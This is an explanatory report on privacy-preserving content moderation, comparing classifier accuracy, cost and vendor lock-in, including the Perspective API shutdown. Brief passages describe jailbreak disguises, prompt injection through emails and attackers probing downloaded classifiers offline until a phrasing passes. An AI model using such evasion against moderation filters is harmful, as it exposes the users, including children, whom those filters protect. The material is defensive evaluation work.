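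Both companies emphasise that their employees won't read customers' content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that this doesn't mean their systems can't see it, because the provider's software has to unlock the data to scan it. When the article appeared, before OpenAI's technical white paper, neither company had published an independent audit or explained what it counted as unsafe. Gogia considers the design entirely workable and thinks the hard part is verifying it.

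Storing data on the customer's side also changes who is responsible for it. If a tutoring company adopted this scheme, it could no longer truthfully tell parents that it deletes chats immediately, because some would stay in its own cloud account for a month. Neither company had addressed whether a court could order such logs to be handed over in a lawsuit against the AI company, a question raised in the article.

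### Exceptions and the customer's own duties

OpenAI now has four arrangements with similar names, and it can move a customer from one to another.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Where content is kept | Can OpenAI staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention | Customer, with OpenAI's approval | Nowhere | No |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer, with approval and extra technical setup | Customer's own storage | No, unless the customer shares it |
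| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly "Eyes Off") | OpenAI, with written notice in advance | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks | OpenAI's servers, for flagged content | Yes |

The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report, applies in every row.

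OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention by giving it written notice, without the severe risk required to impose Safety Retention. A hospital that chose OpenAI because nothing would stay on OpenAI's servers could therefore lose that protection for a particular model. The hospital's contract might still allow it to use the model, because OpenAI lets customers that have signed its healthcare agreement process patient information under either form of retention.

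Providers can also keep a classifier's verdict without keeping the text. Even under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's alerts similarly leave a record of category and severity. These records contain far less than a conversation, but an alert about a small company with few users could still point to one person.

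In return for zero data retention, OpenAI makes customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. The tutoring company therefore couldn't rely on OpenAI to notice a student in danger. Private Safety Processing checks for serious misuse of OpenAI's models, and California law would put the duty to respond to a suicidal child on the chatbot's operator.

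OpenAI's moderation endpoint is eligible for zero data retention but not for Private Retention or Safety Retention. A deployer using the endpoint would have to store and combine messages or scores itself to find patterns in its users' messages, as Roblox does with Sentinel.

All these arrangements limit how long the provider keeps text and who can read it, but the provider's computers still receive the text in readable form. To prevent that, a deployer has to change what it sends or where the classifier decrypts the text.

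### Removing personal details before sending

Redaction replaces names, phone numbers and similar details with labels before a message leaves the deployer's machines. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that does this. According to EgoistAI's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, the model covers eight kinds of detail, including names, private addresses, dates and account numbers, and can run inside a web browser. In the browser, it could remove a student's phone number before the message reached the tutoring company.

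EgoistAI reports that on a corrected version of a standard test set, Privacy Filter found 98.08% of the personal details, and 96.79% of what it masked was personal. The more personal details a message contains, the more likely the filter is to miss at least one. If misses are independent, a message with five has about a 9% chance of reaching the provider with at least one unmasked.

Those figures measure how well the tool finds personal details. A deployer also needs to know how much worse its safety classifier performs on the redacted text, and would have to test that on its own messages. The drop in performance could be serious when the personal detail is what makes a message harmful.

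Suppose a user on a hobby forum writes in December 2026, "I was born on 3 May 2014, is that OK?" Another replies, "Fine by me. Let's keep this between us and switch to another app." The birth date shows that the first user is 12, and any competent grooming classifier should flag the reply. After redaction, the first message reads "I was born on [DATE], is that OK?" and the users could be two adults arranging a date. The classifier could flag every such exchange and produce many false alarms, or let them through and miss cases like this one.

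The forum could instead replace the date with "aged 12", which would hide the exact birthday but keep the relevant age. But then its own software would have to work out which details matter for which harms, which is much of the work it was paying the outside classifier to do.

Redaction also does little to hide the most sensitive part of many messages. The student's question about how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous contains no name, date or number to mask, so it would reach the vendor unchanged. The deployer still has to trust the vendor with any text the filter doesn't remove.

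### Processing in isolated hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that neither the rest of the machine nor the company operating it can read. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the program, which is called remote attestation. A deployer's server would check this fingerprint against the one it expects, then encrypt the message so that only that program can open it. The classifier would decrypt the message inside the protected area and return a verdict. The vendor's employees and ordinary servers would handle only encrypted text.

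Meta built a system like this for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Meta (2025) explains that the app first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. The app then fetches encryption keys from a third party and sends its request through a relay that hides the user's network address from Meta. The relay belongs to the network company Fastly, according to NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Meta hired to assess the system. Cloudflare keeps a log of the approved software and of fingerprints of the prompts given to the model. A log like this would be especially useful for a policy-reading classifier, because the deployer could check that nobody had quietly changed the policy.

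This arrangement hides text from the vendor's staff, but the deployer has to trust several other parties. The chip maker must have built the isolation properly, and researchers have found attacks on current hardware. Someone also has to read the program's code, because a fingerprint only proves which program is running, and a classifier that copied every message to a log would have a valid fingerprint too.

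Outside reviews help with this, but they don't always cover the most important part. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a comparable system, and examined its architecture and AI safety modules. The review excluded the underlying confidential-computing platform, which uses AMD's technology to isolate memory. It therefore gives some assurance about what Google built on the platform, but little about whether the platform isolates memory as intended.

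Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which users' devices specify the processing steps they permit, and a key service in isolated hardware releases decryption keys only to those steps. A deployer could use the same idea to let a vendor run only one named classifier on its messages. Google's system also adds statistical noise to its results to hide what any one user contributed. Moderation can't use that protection because it has to reach a verdict on each individual message.

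Isolation shouldn't reduce accuracy, because the same classifier reads the same text. Encryption, attestation and any relay add delay, but public figures for the delay on a moderation call are hard to find, so a deployer would need to measure it. The bigger difficulty is probably running the service. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Moderation makes all three worse. Vendors update classifiers as attackers find new tricks, and each update changes the software's fingerprint, so someone has to approve the new version. When the classifier makes a mistake, the vendor can't look at the message to find out why.

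### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The deployer encrypts a message with its own key, and the vendor runs the classifier on the encrypted message and returns a score that only the deployer can decrypt.

For example, suppose a classifier counts only two words, giving "tablets" a weight of 0.6 and "worksheet" a weight of −0.4. The student's message contains each word once, so the deployer sends the vendor two encrypted 1s. The vendor multiplies the first by 0.6 and the second by −0.4, adds the results, and gets an encrypted 0.2. It never learns which words the message contained or what the score was.

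Homomorphic encryption hides more than isolated hardware does, because even the vendor's software never sees the text. The deployer still has to trust the vendor to run the right classifier, since encryption alone doesn't prove which weights the vendor used. The vendor can also see which customer is calling, how often, and roughly how much data it sends. The method suits a deployer checking its own users, but it doesn't help a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic catch misuse by its customers, because the provider can't read the verdict.

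Speed is the main obstacle. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform billions of multiplications and, between them, steps that aren't simple sums or products. Encrypted versions usually replace those steps with approximations, which can reduce accuracy, and they must repeatedly clear away noise that builds up in the encrypted numbers. Encryption has typically slowed classifiers by a factor of thousands or more. HaloGuard 2.0, the open guard model from the first section, needs 0.37 milliseconds per token on ordinary text. Even a thousandfold slowdown would mean more than a minute to check a 200-token reply, which is too long for a chatbot.

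Cryptography of this kind is more practical for simpler jobs. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a protocol that combines encrypted values from many Android devices and reveals only a noisy total. Small groups of the devices hold the hints needed to decrypt the total. Google wants to use such totals to help improve SafetyCore, a service that supports Android's safety features. The protocol doesn't classify messages, though, and SafetyCore runs on the phone, so the content never has to be sent elsewhere for checking.

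## Do local classifiers work as well as hosted ones?

A deployer that runs the classifier on its own machines never sends messages to a vendor, so it needs no encryption scheme to hide them. For a long time, though, local classifiers were less accurate than hosted ones. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which Meta's open-weight Llama 2 judged toxic comments correctly 63% of the time, against 70–73% for closed models.

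The best downloadable classifiers now match or beat hosted ones in tests from 2025 and 2026. But their lead over the big hosted moderation services is smaller than it appears from the headline scores, and a hosted service is often cheaper at moderate volumes.

### Accuracy on general harms

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on accuracy, delay and price. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells classifiers. To test the systems on user messages, they assembled 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some by hand, took others from existing datasets and generated the rest with a language model. To test the systems on replies, they had a model write 1,000 harmful replies and 300 harmless ones. They ran nearly all the systems discussed below five times each.

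| Classifier | Where it ran | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms on prompts | Harmful replies caught | Delay per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Locally | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 s |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | Locally | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.19 s |
| Lakera Guard | Hosted | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | Hosted | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 1.04 s |
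| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Hosted (open weights) | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.51 s |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Hosted | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.34 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | Hosted (open weights) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 s |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hosted | 52.9% (one run) | 1.7% | Not reported | Not timed |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | Locally | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 s |

Local classifiers vary in quality. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese developer Qwen, beat OpenAI's free classifier by about 21 points on prompts and 26 on replies, but Google's ShieldGemma, which ran locally, missed more than four in five harmful prompts. Llama Guard 4 ran on the servers of Together AI, a hosting company, and would presumably make much the same mistakes on a deployer's own servers.

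Much of the gap comes from what each classifier is meant to catch. Azure's service covers only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The benchmark also counts hacking, privacy violations, scams and dishonesty at work, such as stealing a colleague's ideas, as harmful. Azure caught 7% of the hacking prompts and 13% of the privacy ones. On the four benchmark categories closest to its own, it caught 87% on average, against 94% for the larger Qwen3Guard, which cuts the gap from 42 points to about 7. OpenAI's classifier covers more kinds of harm than Azure's, and on the same four categories its gap with Qwen3Guard falls from 21 points to 12.

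For the tutoring chatbot, self-harm is probably the category that matters most. The larger Qwen3Guard caught 91 of the 100 self-harm prompts, Azure 90 and OpenAI's classifier about 87. With only 100 prompts, those differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 caught about 67, so a strong general-purpose model isn't necessarily a safe substitute for a dedicated classifier.

These scores don't show how any classifier would treat the student's question about paracetamol. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, so every prompt is either plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Their self-harm examples include someone asking how much cold medicine it would take never to wake up. They also scored Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts content it labels "controversial" as harmful. In the looser mode, the 8-billion-parameter version caught only 82.3% of harmful prompts. Strict mode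 had no downside here because none of the harmless prompts were borderline, but on a real product it would probably flag many chemistry worksheets.

Even a classifier that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could have a true false alarm rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 130,000 of ten million harmless messages.

Neither local nor hosted classifiers are clearly faster. Only the hosted timings include network delay, measured from a single US data centre. Most of these classifiers, whether local or hosted, respond in under half a second.

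### Disguised attacks

Local specialist classifiers do much worse when users disguise harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues applied 13 jailbreak techniques, such as odd spellings and role play, to plain requests, then added three other collections of attacks. They also disguised harmless requests in similar ways to test whether a detector reacted to the harm or to the disguise.

GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the disguised harmless requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came close, at 88.2% and 14.7%, and a deployer can run it on its own data-centre GPU. The small detectors built for this job mostly reacted to the disguise. PIGuard, which runs locally, caught 72.7% of the attacks but flagged 58.5% of the harmless requests. The hosted Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, which would make it unusable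 for most products if many harmless users disguised their requests this way.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which text that a model reads, such as an email, contains instructions meant to take control of the model. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false alarm rate of 14.4%. A deployer could reasonably run PIGuard on the text its agents read and a larger model on what its users type.

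### General-purpose models as moderators

Some deployers skip dedicated classifiers and ask a general-purpose model whether a post breaks the rules. Chou and colleagues tested this on 3,306 English posts from Bluesky, a Twitter-like social network that publishes its moderators' decisions. The moderators had labelled some of the posts as rude, intolerant or threatening. Two of the researchers also labelled the 520 posts marked as rude and 786 random unlabelled posts. The team gave seven models Bluesky's short definition of each offence and asked for a yes or no.

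On posts where the human labels agreed, the three open-weight models caught 81–97% of violations (sensitivity), and the four closed models caught 72–98%. The open models correctly passed 91–100% of the harmless posts (specificity), and the closed models passed 93–99%. No model was best at all three offences. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84–91% of posts, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another (83–92%).

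Overlapping ranges don't prove that the two groups are equal, and neither group had a clean test. Microsoft hosted three of the closed models, and in the threat test its built-in filter flagged 255 posts sent to GPT-5 and 324 sent to GPT-4o. The researchers counted each flag as a "yes", so the closed models' scores partly measure Microsoft's filter. The open model gpt-oss-20b ran on Amazon's servers, although it fits on a single gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Its reasoning also exceeded a 10,000-token limit on 60 posts, which the researchers dropped from the results, but a live product would have to either show or block those posts.

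A specificity of 91% would also be poor in practice. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with 100 harmful ones, a classifier with that specificity would wrongly flag 891 harmless messages and correctly flag at most 100 harmful ones.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested open models and two OpenAI models on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven older benchmarks. About half the items are harmful. The open-weight Qwen2.5-32B got 86.4% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got 85.6%. Hu treats the Qwen score as only indicative, because the model ran at different numerical precision on different benchmarks.

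Qwen2.5-32B flagged more harmless items than GPT-5.4-mini (18.6% versus 9.7%) but missed fewer harmful ones (8.7% versus 19.4%). On real traffic, this difference matters far more than the gap in accuracy. If 1% of messages are harmful, Qwen2.5-32B is the better choice only for a deployer that considers a miss at least 82 times as bad as a false alarm. A company watching for suicidal teenagers might well take that view, but a forum that filters insults probably wouldn't.

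The choice among local models matters even more. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and a larger ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A deployer that picks a model by its popularity could get a much worse classifier than a free hosted service.

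A deployer can read the internal probabilities of any model it runs itself, an advantage of local models that accuracy scores don't capture. OpenAI's interface hides these probabilities for GPT-5.4-mini. All six general-purpose open models gave probabilities much higher than their record justified, but a single correction factor for each model, which relies on access to those probabilities, cut this error 2.8- to 6-fold. The probabilities also help decide which items people should check. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4%.

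### Specialist subjects and less-served languages

A user might ask a bank's chatbot how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about that risk. A general classifier can easily miss this because no word in the request looks dangerous.

*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a downloadable guard model for finance, medicine and law, along with a test set of 2,275 items. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how much harmful content a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct. On prompts, ExpGuard scored 93.3 and WildGuard, an older open guard model, scored 84.4. Azure scored 14.1 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5.

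These numbers overstate ExpGuard's advantage. The same team built the model and the test, generated examples for both with the same method, and had experts check only the finance items. Most of the test also covers content that the hosted services' providers never promised to catch. On an older test set that OpenAI released for its own moderation categories, Azure scored 80.6 and OpenAI 79.0, slightly ahead of ExpGuard at 77.3. The hosted services handle their own categories reasonably well, but they are nearly useless for detecting financial deception.

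Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, and it still scored 85.3 on their test. The specialist examples added another eight points. A bank could therefore get most of the benefit from a good general guard model, and a bank that runs its own classifier can add more specialist examples at any time.

Language makes a similar difference. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on 21,640 prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Burmese and Tamil. Fluent speakers corrected the translations and wrote many of the prompts. The scores below, also out of 100, measure how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones across all possible thresholds, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a low score. The last column covers requests that touch on local taboos and customs.

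| Classifier | General harms, English | General harms, Southeast Asian languages | Local taboos, Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (hosted, general-purpose) | 94.9 | 92.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion (downloadable) | 94.1 | 90.6 | 45.9 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION, 27 billion (downloadable, general-purpose) | 90.9 | 88.5 | 64.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 0.5 billion (downloadable) | 91.3 | 75.8 | 32.4 |
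| OpenAI moderation (hosted) | 88.0 | 78.3 | 40.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety (hosted) | 80.0 | 74.5 | 30.2 |
| Google Model Armor (hosted) | 79.1 | 72.5 | 33.8 |

All four hosted moderation services in the test scored below the good downloadable models. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since some hosted services return only a few severity levels, which makes fine ranking impossible. OpenAI's service scored almost ten points lower outside English, and very small local models also do worse in other languages. PolyGuard-Qwen beat OpenAI's service in English but fell behind it in the Southeast Asian languages. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages for the classifiers overall.

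No classifier handled local taboos well. The best scores on them in these languages were 65.3, from the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3, and 64.7, from Gemma-SEA-LION, a version of Gemma trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text. The regional training gave no advantage by itself. But when Tasawong and colleagues instructed Gemma-SEA-LION to consider the norms of the country concerned, its score in the regional languages rose by 7.3 points. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points. A deployer in Bangkok can download a model already trained on text from the region, whereas one that uses a hosted moderation service has to wait for the vendor to make Thailand a priority.

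### Which local models suit which jobs

The fastest local classifiers are encoders, small models that score a text directly instead of writing an answer word by word. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a family of encoders with 145 to 209 million parameters that check for harm and find personal details in the same pass. A compact version handled 193 requests a second on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. It took about 0.02 seconds to process a single request, compared with 0.74 for WildGuard.

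These encoders lose a little quality on some tasks and a lot on others. Across five tests, the largest averaged an F1 of 76.9, compared with 83.3 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On replies in many languages, the encoder scored 58.9 against 74.8. Minko and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a stronger model. On a busy English-language forum, an encoder could then clear most posts cheaply and leave few for the larger model.

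A mid-sized guard model is the simplest choice for standard harms. In BELLS-O, the detection rate of Qwen3Guard's 0.6-billion-parameter version was only about two to three points lower than that of the 8-billion one, and the smaller version can share a GPU with other software.

Enforcing rules that no standard list contains requires a larger model that can read the deployer's policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. This model is somewhat less accurate on ordinary harms. OpenAI has conceded that a classifier trained on enough good examples can outperform it, and its score of 89.0% on prompts, below that of much smaller trained classifiers, is consistent with this. But a test on general harms doesn't measure how well the model follows a policy the deployer has just written. A deployer with a stable policy and enough examples should probably train a classifier, and one whose rules keep changing should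 use the policy-reading model.

### What ten million checks a month cost

Suppose a deployer makes ten million checks a month, each 300 tokens long, for a total of three billion tokens. The table applies the list prices per million tokens that Waibl and colleagues collected. Their costs per prompt would be wrong here because their prompts are much shorter.

The last column shows the monthly volume at which the hosted service would cost as much as renting one A100 around the clock. At $1.50 an hour, the rental costs $1,095 for a 730-hour month.

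| Hosted service | Price | Ten million checks | Same cost as one A100 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Free, up to a rate limit | $0 | Never |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.07 per million tokens in, $0.30 out | $510, with 100 tokens of output per check | 21 million checks |
| Llama Guard 4 | $0.20 per million tokens | $600 | 18 million checks |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 per million tokens in | $5,250 plus output | 2.1 million checks |
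| Azure AI Content Safety | About $0.76 per 1,000 records | $15,200 | 0.7 million checks |

The billing unit matters for Azure's estimate. Microsoft charges per record of up to 1,000 characters. Waibl and colleagues convert this to $3.04 per million tokens by assuming four characters per token, which would put the bill at $9,120. But a 300-token message has about 1,200 characters and takes up two records, so the deployer would pay $15,200. Trimming messages to 250 tokens would halve that bill.

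The price of gpt-oss-safeguard depends heavily on the policy's length, because the deployer sends the policy with every message. If the 300 tokens cover only the message, a 1,000-token policy would add $700 a month, more than the rest of the bill.

One A100 can handle the average traffic. Ten million checks a month is just under four a second, and the larger Qwen3Guard took about 27 milliseconds per reply when it processed them in large batches, or roughly 37 a second. At that speed, a month's checks take 76 hours and $113 of GPU time. The deployer pays $1,095 because that price also covers the other 654 hours, when the card is idle. A hosting company can charge so little per token because it spreads the cost of idle time over many customers.

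Real traffic would use the card less efficiently, because messages arrive in peaks and a chatbot can't hold a student's question until 511 others arrive to fill the batch. Without batching, even the faster H100 processes only about five short prompts a second, barely above the average load.

Staff can cost more than the hardware. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends a tenth of their time on the classifier, that adds $1,250 a month. A second A100, in case the first fails, brings the total to $3,440 a month. The deployer would then need 57 million checks a month to save money compared with hosted Llama Guard 4, but only 2.3 million compared with Azure.

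So at ten million checks, a deployer leaving Azure would save money by running its own classifier, while one leaving OpenAI's free service would pay more in return for privacy or better coverage. Running a classifier would cost less for a company that already runs its own chat model and has spare GPU capacity. These estimates are for a rented GPU, so the text would still be on a cloud company's hardware. This adds no new recipient if the rest of the product runs on the same cloud.

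Both hosted and local classifiers cost money to test. A hosted vendor can change its model on its own schedule, which forces customers to re-test. A local deployer chooses when to update but has to do all the work itself, including setting new thresholds if the new model's scores use a different scale. Results can also change when the model doesn't. ThinkGuard, a downloadable guard model, had a detection rate for harmful prompts nine percentage points higher in the five repeated BELLS-O runs than in a single run about six months earlier. Downloaded weights don't change by themselves, so the researchers probably ran the model differently.

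A useful test also needs many labelled messages. To show that a classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, using the method that gave the 1.3% limit earlier, a deployer would need about 3,800 harmless messages with no false alarms. At a minute each, labelling those would take one person about 64 hours, and labelling harmful messages would take more time.

### What running locally doesn't solve

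A local classifier doesn't improve after installation unless somebody updates it. Choi and colleagues warn that abuse changes quickly and that their training data will need regular additions. If teenagers start using a new code word for self-harm, a hosted vendor can retrain its model and switch every customer over at once. A local deployer first has to notice the word. If its model reads a written policy, the deployer can then add a line to that policy. Otherwise it has to retrain the model or wait for the developer to release new weights.

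The deployer also sees only its own traffic. Someone grooming children on five games might send each child a few harmless-looking messages, and none of the five companies would see the pattern. A vendor that served all five could in principle connect the accounts, but only if it kept the messages or data derived from them. OpenAI says its moderation endpoint keeps neither.

Attackers can download an open-weight classifier too. They can try thousands of phrasings on their own computers until one gets through, and nobody will see the failed attempts. The deployer can make this testing less reliable by changing the threshold or training the model further on private examples, because the attackers' copy will then no longer behave exactly like the deployer's.

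A deployer that runs the classifier in-house also holds the most sensitive records itself. Its logs may contain the student's question next to a high self-harm score, and a small company may protect them less well than Microsoft would. Ordinary precautions can reduce this risk. The deployer can log the decision without the text where possible, limit who can read flagged messages, and delete them on a schedule, since keeping them all indefinitely would undo most of the privacy gained by moving in-house.

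Finally, a local classifier depends on other people's software. Waibl and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both used vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, which relies on many other packages. If an attacker slipped malicious code into any of this software, it would run on a machine that processes every user's messages. Model files in some older formats can also run hidden code when opened. A deployer can reduce the risk by using a format that holds only data, fixing the exact version of each package and checking downloads against published fingerprints. It can also block the classifier's machine from connecting to the internet. The classifier can work without a connection, and blocking it would make it much harder for malicious code to send the messages anywhere.

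## How hard is it to leave a moderation vendor?

If a vendor shuts down a hosted classifier, its customers have to replace it or moderate without it. On 31 December 2026, for example, Google's Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API, a free service that many news sites and forums use to find abusive comments.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back scores from 0 to 1 for six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that it is likely to make people leave a discussion.

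Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in February 2021, according to Jigsaw (2021). Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, give that as its peak, but usage seems to have kept growing. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion requests a day, from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. The number of comments is probably lower, because some sites check a comment both before and after the user posts it.

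The New York Times is one of Perspective's best-known customers. In 2016 it could open comments on only about 10% of its articles because careful moderation took so long, according to Google's *New York Times*. It then built a tool that uses Perspective's scores to prioritise comments for moderators and approve those most likely to pass a manual review. In 2021 the paper's community editor said this had let it open about a third more articles to comments, while Jigsaw now says the number tripled. The Portuguese media company Cofina reported needing 60% less human moderation. These results come from Jigsaw's own publicity, but they show why a newsroom might build its comment system around the scores.

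Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also used the service to measure the toxicity of their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and accepted plain text. Hartmann and colleagues add that it arrived when platforms needed such a tool, since Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring them to remove clearly illegal content. Once the main research benchmarks used Perspective, switching to another tool would also have made researchers' results harder to compare with everyone else's.

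Jigsaw attributes Perspective's closure to its own move towards new challenges and to advances in AI, which it says have reduced demand for a standalone tool. Its notice gives no usage figures to support this. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026. It offers no direct help with migration, but points customers to tools that Perspective inspired, without naming them.

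Discourse, whose forum software has an official Perspective plugin, has been contacting customers who used the plugin and moving them to an automated workflow built on "Decision models". It describes these models as very cheap and includes them in every hosting plan. Some customers already used a general-purpose language model to apply their community's own rules, which fits Jigsaw's account of falling demand. Other forum owners were less prepared. One wrote that Perspective was the only toxicity tool they had, because Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community.

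Discourse had also tried Detoxify, a set of open models that a deployer can run itself. It found that the models worked well on zero-tolerance forums, such as those run by brands, but flagged too much on more relaxed ones, and it planned to drop Detoxify. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so a forum that switches to it keeps much of Jigsaw's idea of what counts as toxic.

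The vendor Moderation API advertises migration in under an hour. ExtraLenses' *The self-hosted Perspective API replacement* offers software that customers can run themselves without changing their moderation code. An hour may well be enough to connect a new service, but checking whether its scores mean the same thing as the old service's takes much longer.

### The cost of silent retraining

Perspective's scores were changing long before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting customers choose a version, and warned that it couldn't announce every update.

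Research papers are a good record of the consequences, because others can rescore the same text. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers compared it with other classifiers or human labels in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure toxicity in online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques of Perspective.

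Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 sentence openings that its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020. When they rescored the same text in February 2023, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic (above 0.5) to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. By the paper's own counts, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or 46%, although the paper reports a 49% fall and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure.

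Many of the changes look like improvements. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The new version also gave high scores to several obscene compound words that the old version had missed.

An update can make an old threshold useless even if it improves the classifier. The dataset originally had 25,000 full sentences scoring 0.75 or more, but only 5,228 after the newer version rescored it. A forum's flags probably wouldn't have dropped as steeply. The dataset included those sentences because the old version scored them highly, so they contained an unusually large share of its false alarms.

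The changes were smaller for text that nobody had selected by its score. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. In April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' saved outputs. Thirteen models got a different result, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The results changed because HELM had scored its older entries with an earlier version of Perspective.

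A deployer can have the same problem with a current vendor. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, an LG Electronics developer named Lee reported that Azure's built-in filter had become less strict although nobody had changed its settings. Korean requests that it used to block as high-severity violence now passed as low. Lee asked whether Microsoft had changed the model and whether customers could see a history of changes. Microsoft's public reply recommended filter settings that would block the prompts but answered neither question. One of the requests only asked for the latest IT news, so the filter may have improved, but Lee had no way to tell whether the change was an upgrade or a fault.

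### What a deployer has to replace

A new vendor's categories may not match the old one's. OpenAI's 13 categories include harassment and hate, but none corresponds exactly to Perspective's toxicity category. Vettly's *Migrate from Perspective API* maps both toxicity and severe toxicity to harassment, which removes a distinction that some forums use. Discourse's plugin guide gives the example of a friendly message containing a swear word, which the standard toxicity model flags and the severe one doesn't. OpenAI also has no profanity category, so a children's site that hides swearing would need another tool.

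The results also come in different forms.

| Service | What it returns | What the deployer can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | A score from 0 to 1 for each attribute | Any cut-off |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | A flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | Any cut-off, or OpenAI's own flags |
| Azure AI Content Safety | A whole-number severity, on a scale of up to 0–7, for each of four categories | The severity at which to act |
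| Google Model Armor | Whether the content matches a filter, with low, medium or high confidence | The lowest confidence that counts |
| Lakera Guard | Flagged or not flagged | How strict the detectors are |

A forum that blocks comments scoring 0.7 on Perspective can't convert that threshold to an Azure severity level by multiplying it by seven, because Azure's severity measures how bad the content is, while Perspective's score measures how sure the model is that the comment is toxic. An unmistakable but mild insult could score high on Perspective and low on Azure. Tasawong and colleagues had to assign numbers to some services' levels before they could include those services in their comparison, and a deployer's software would have to do something similar.

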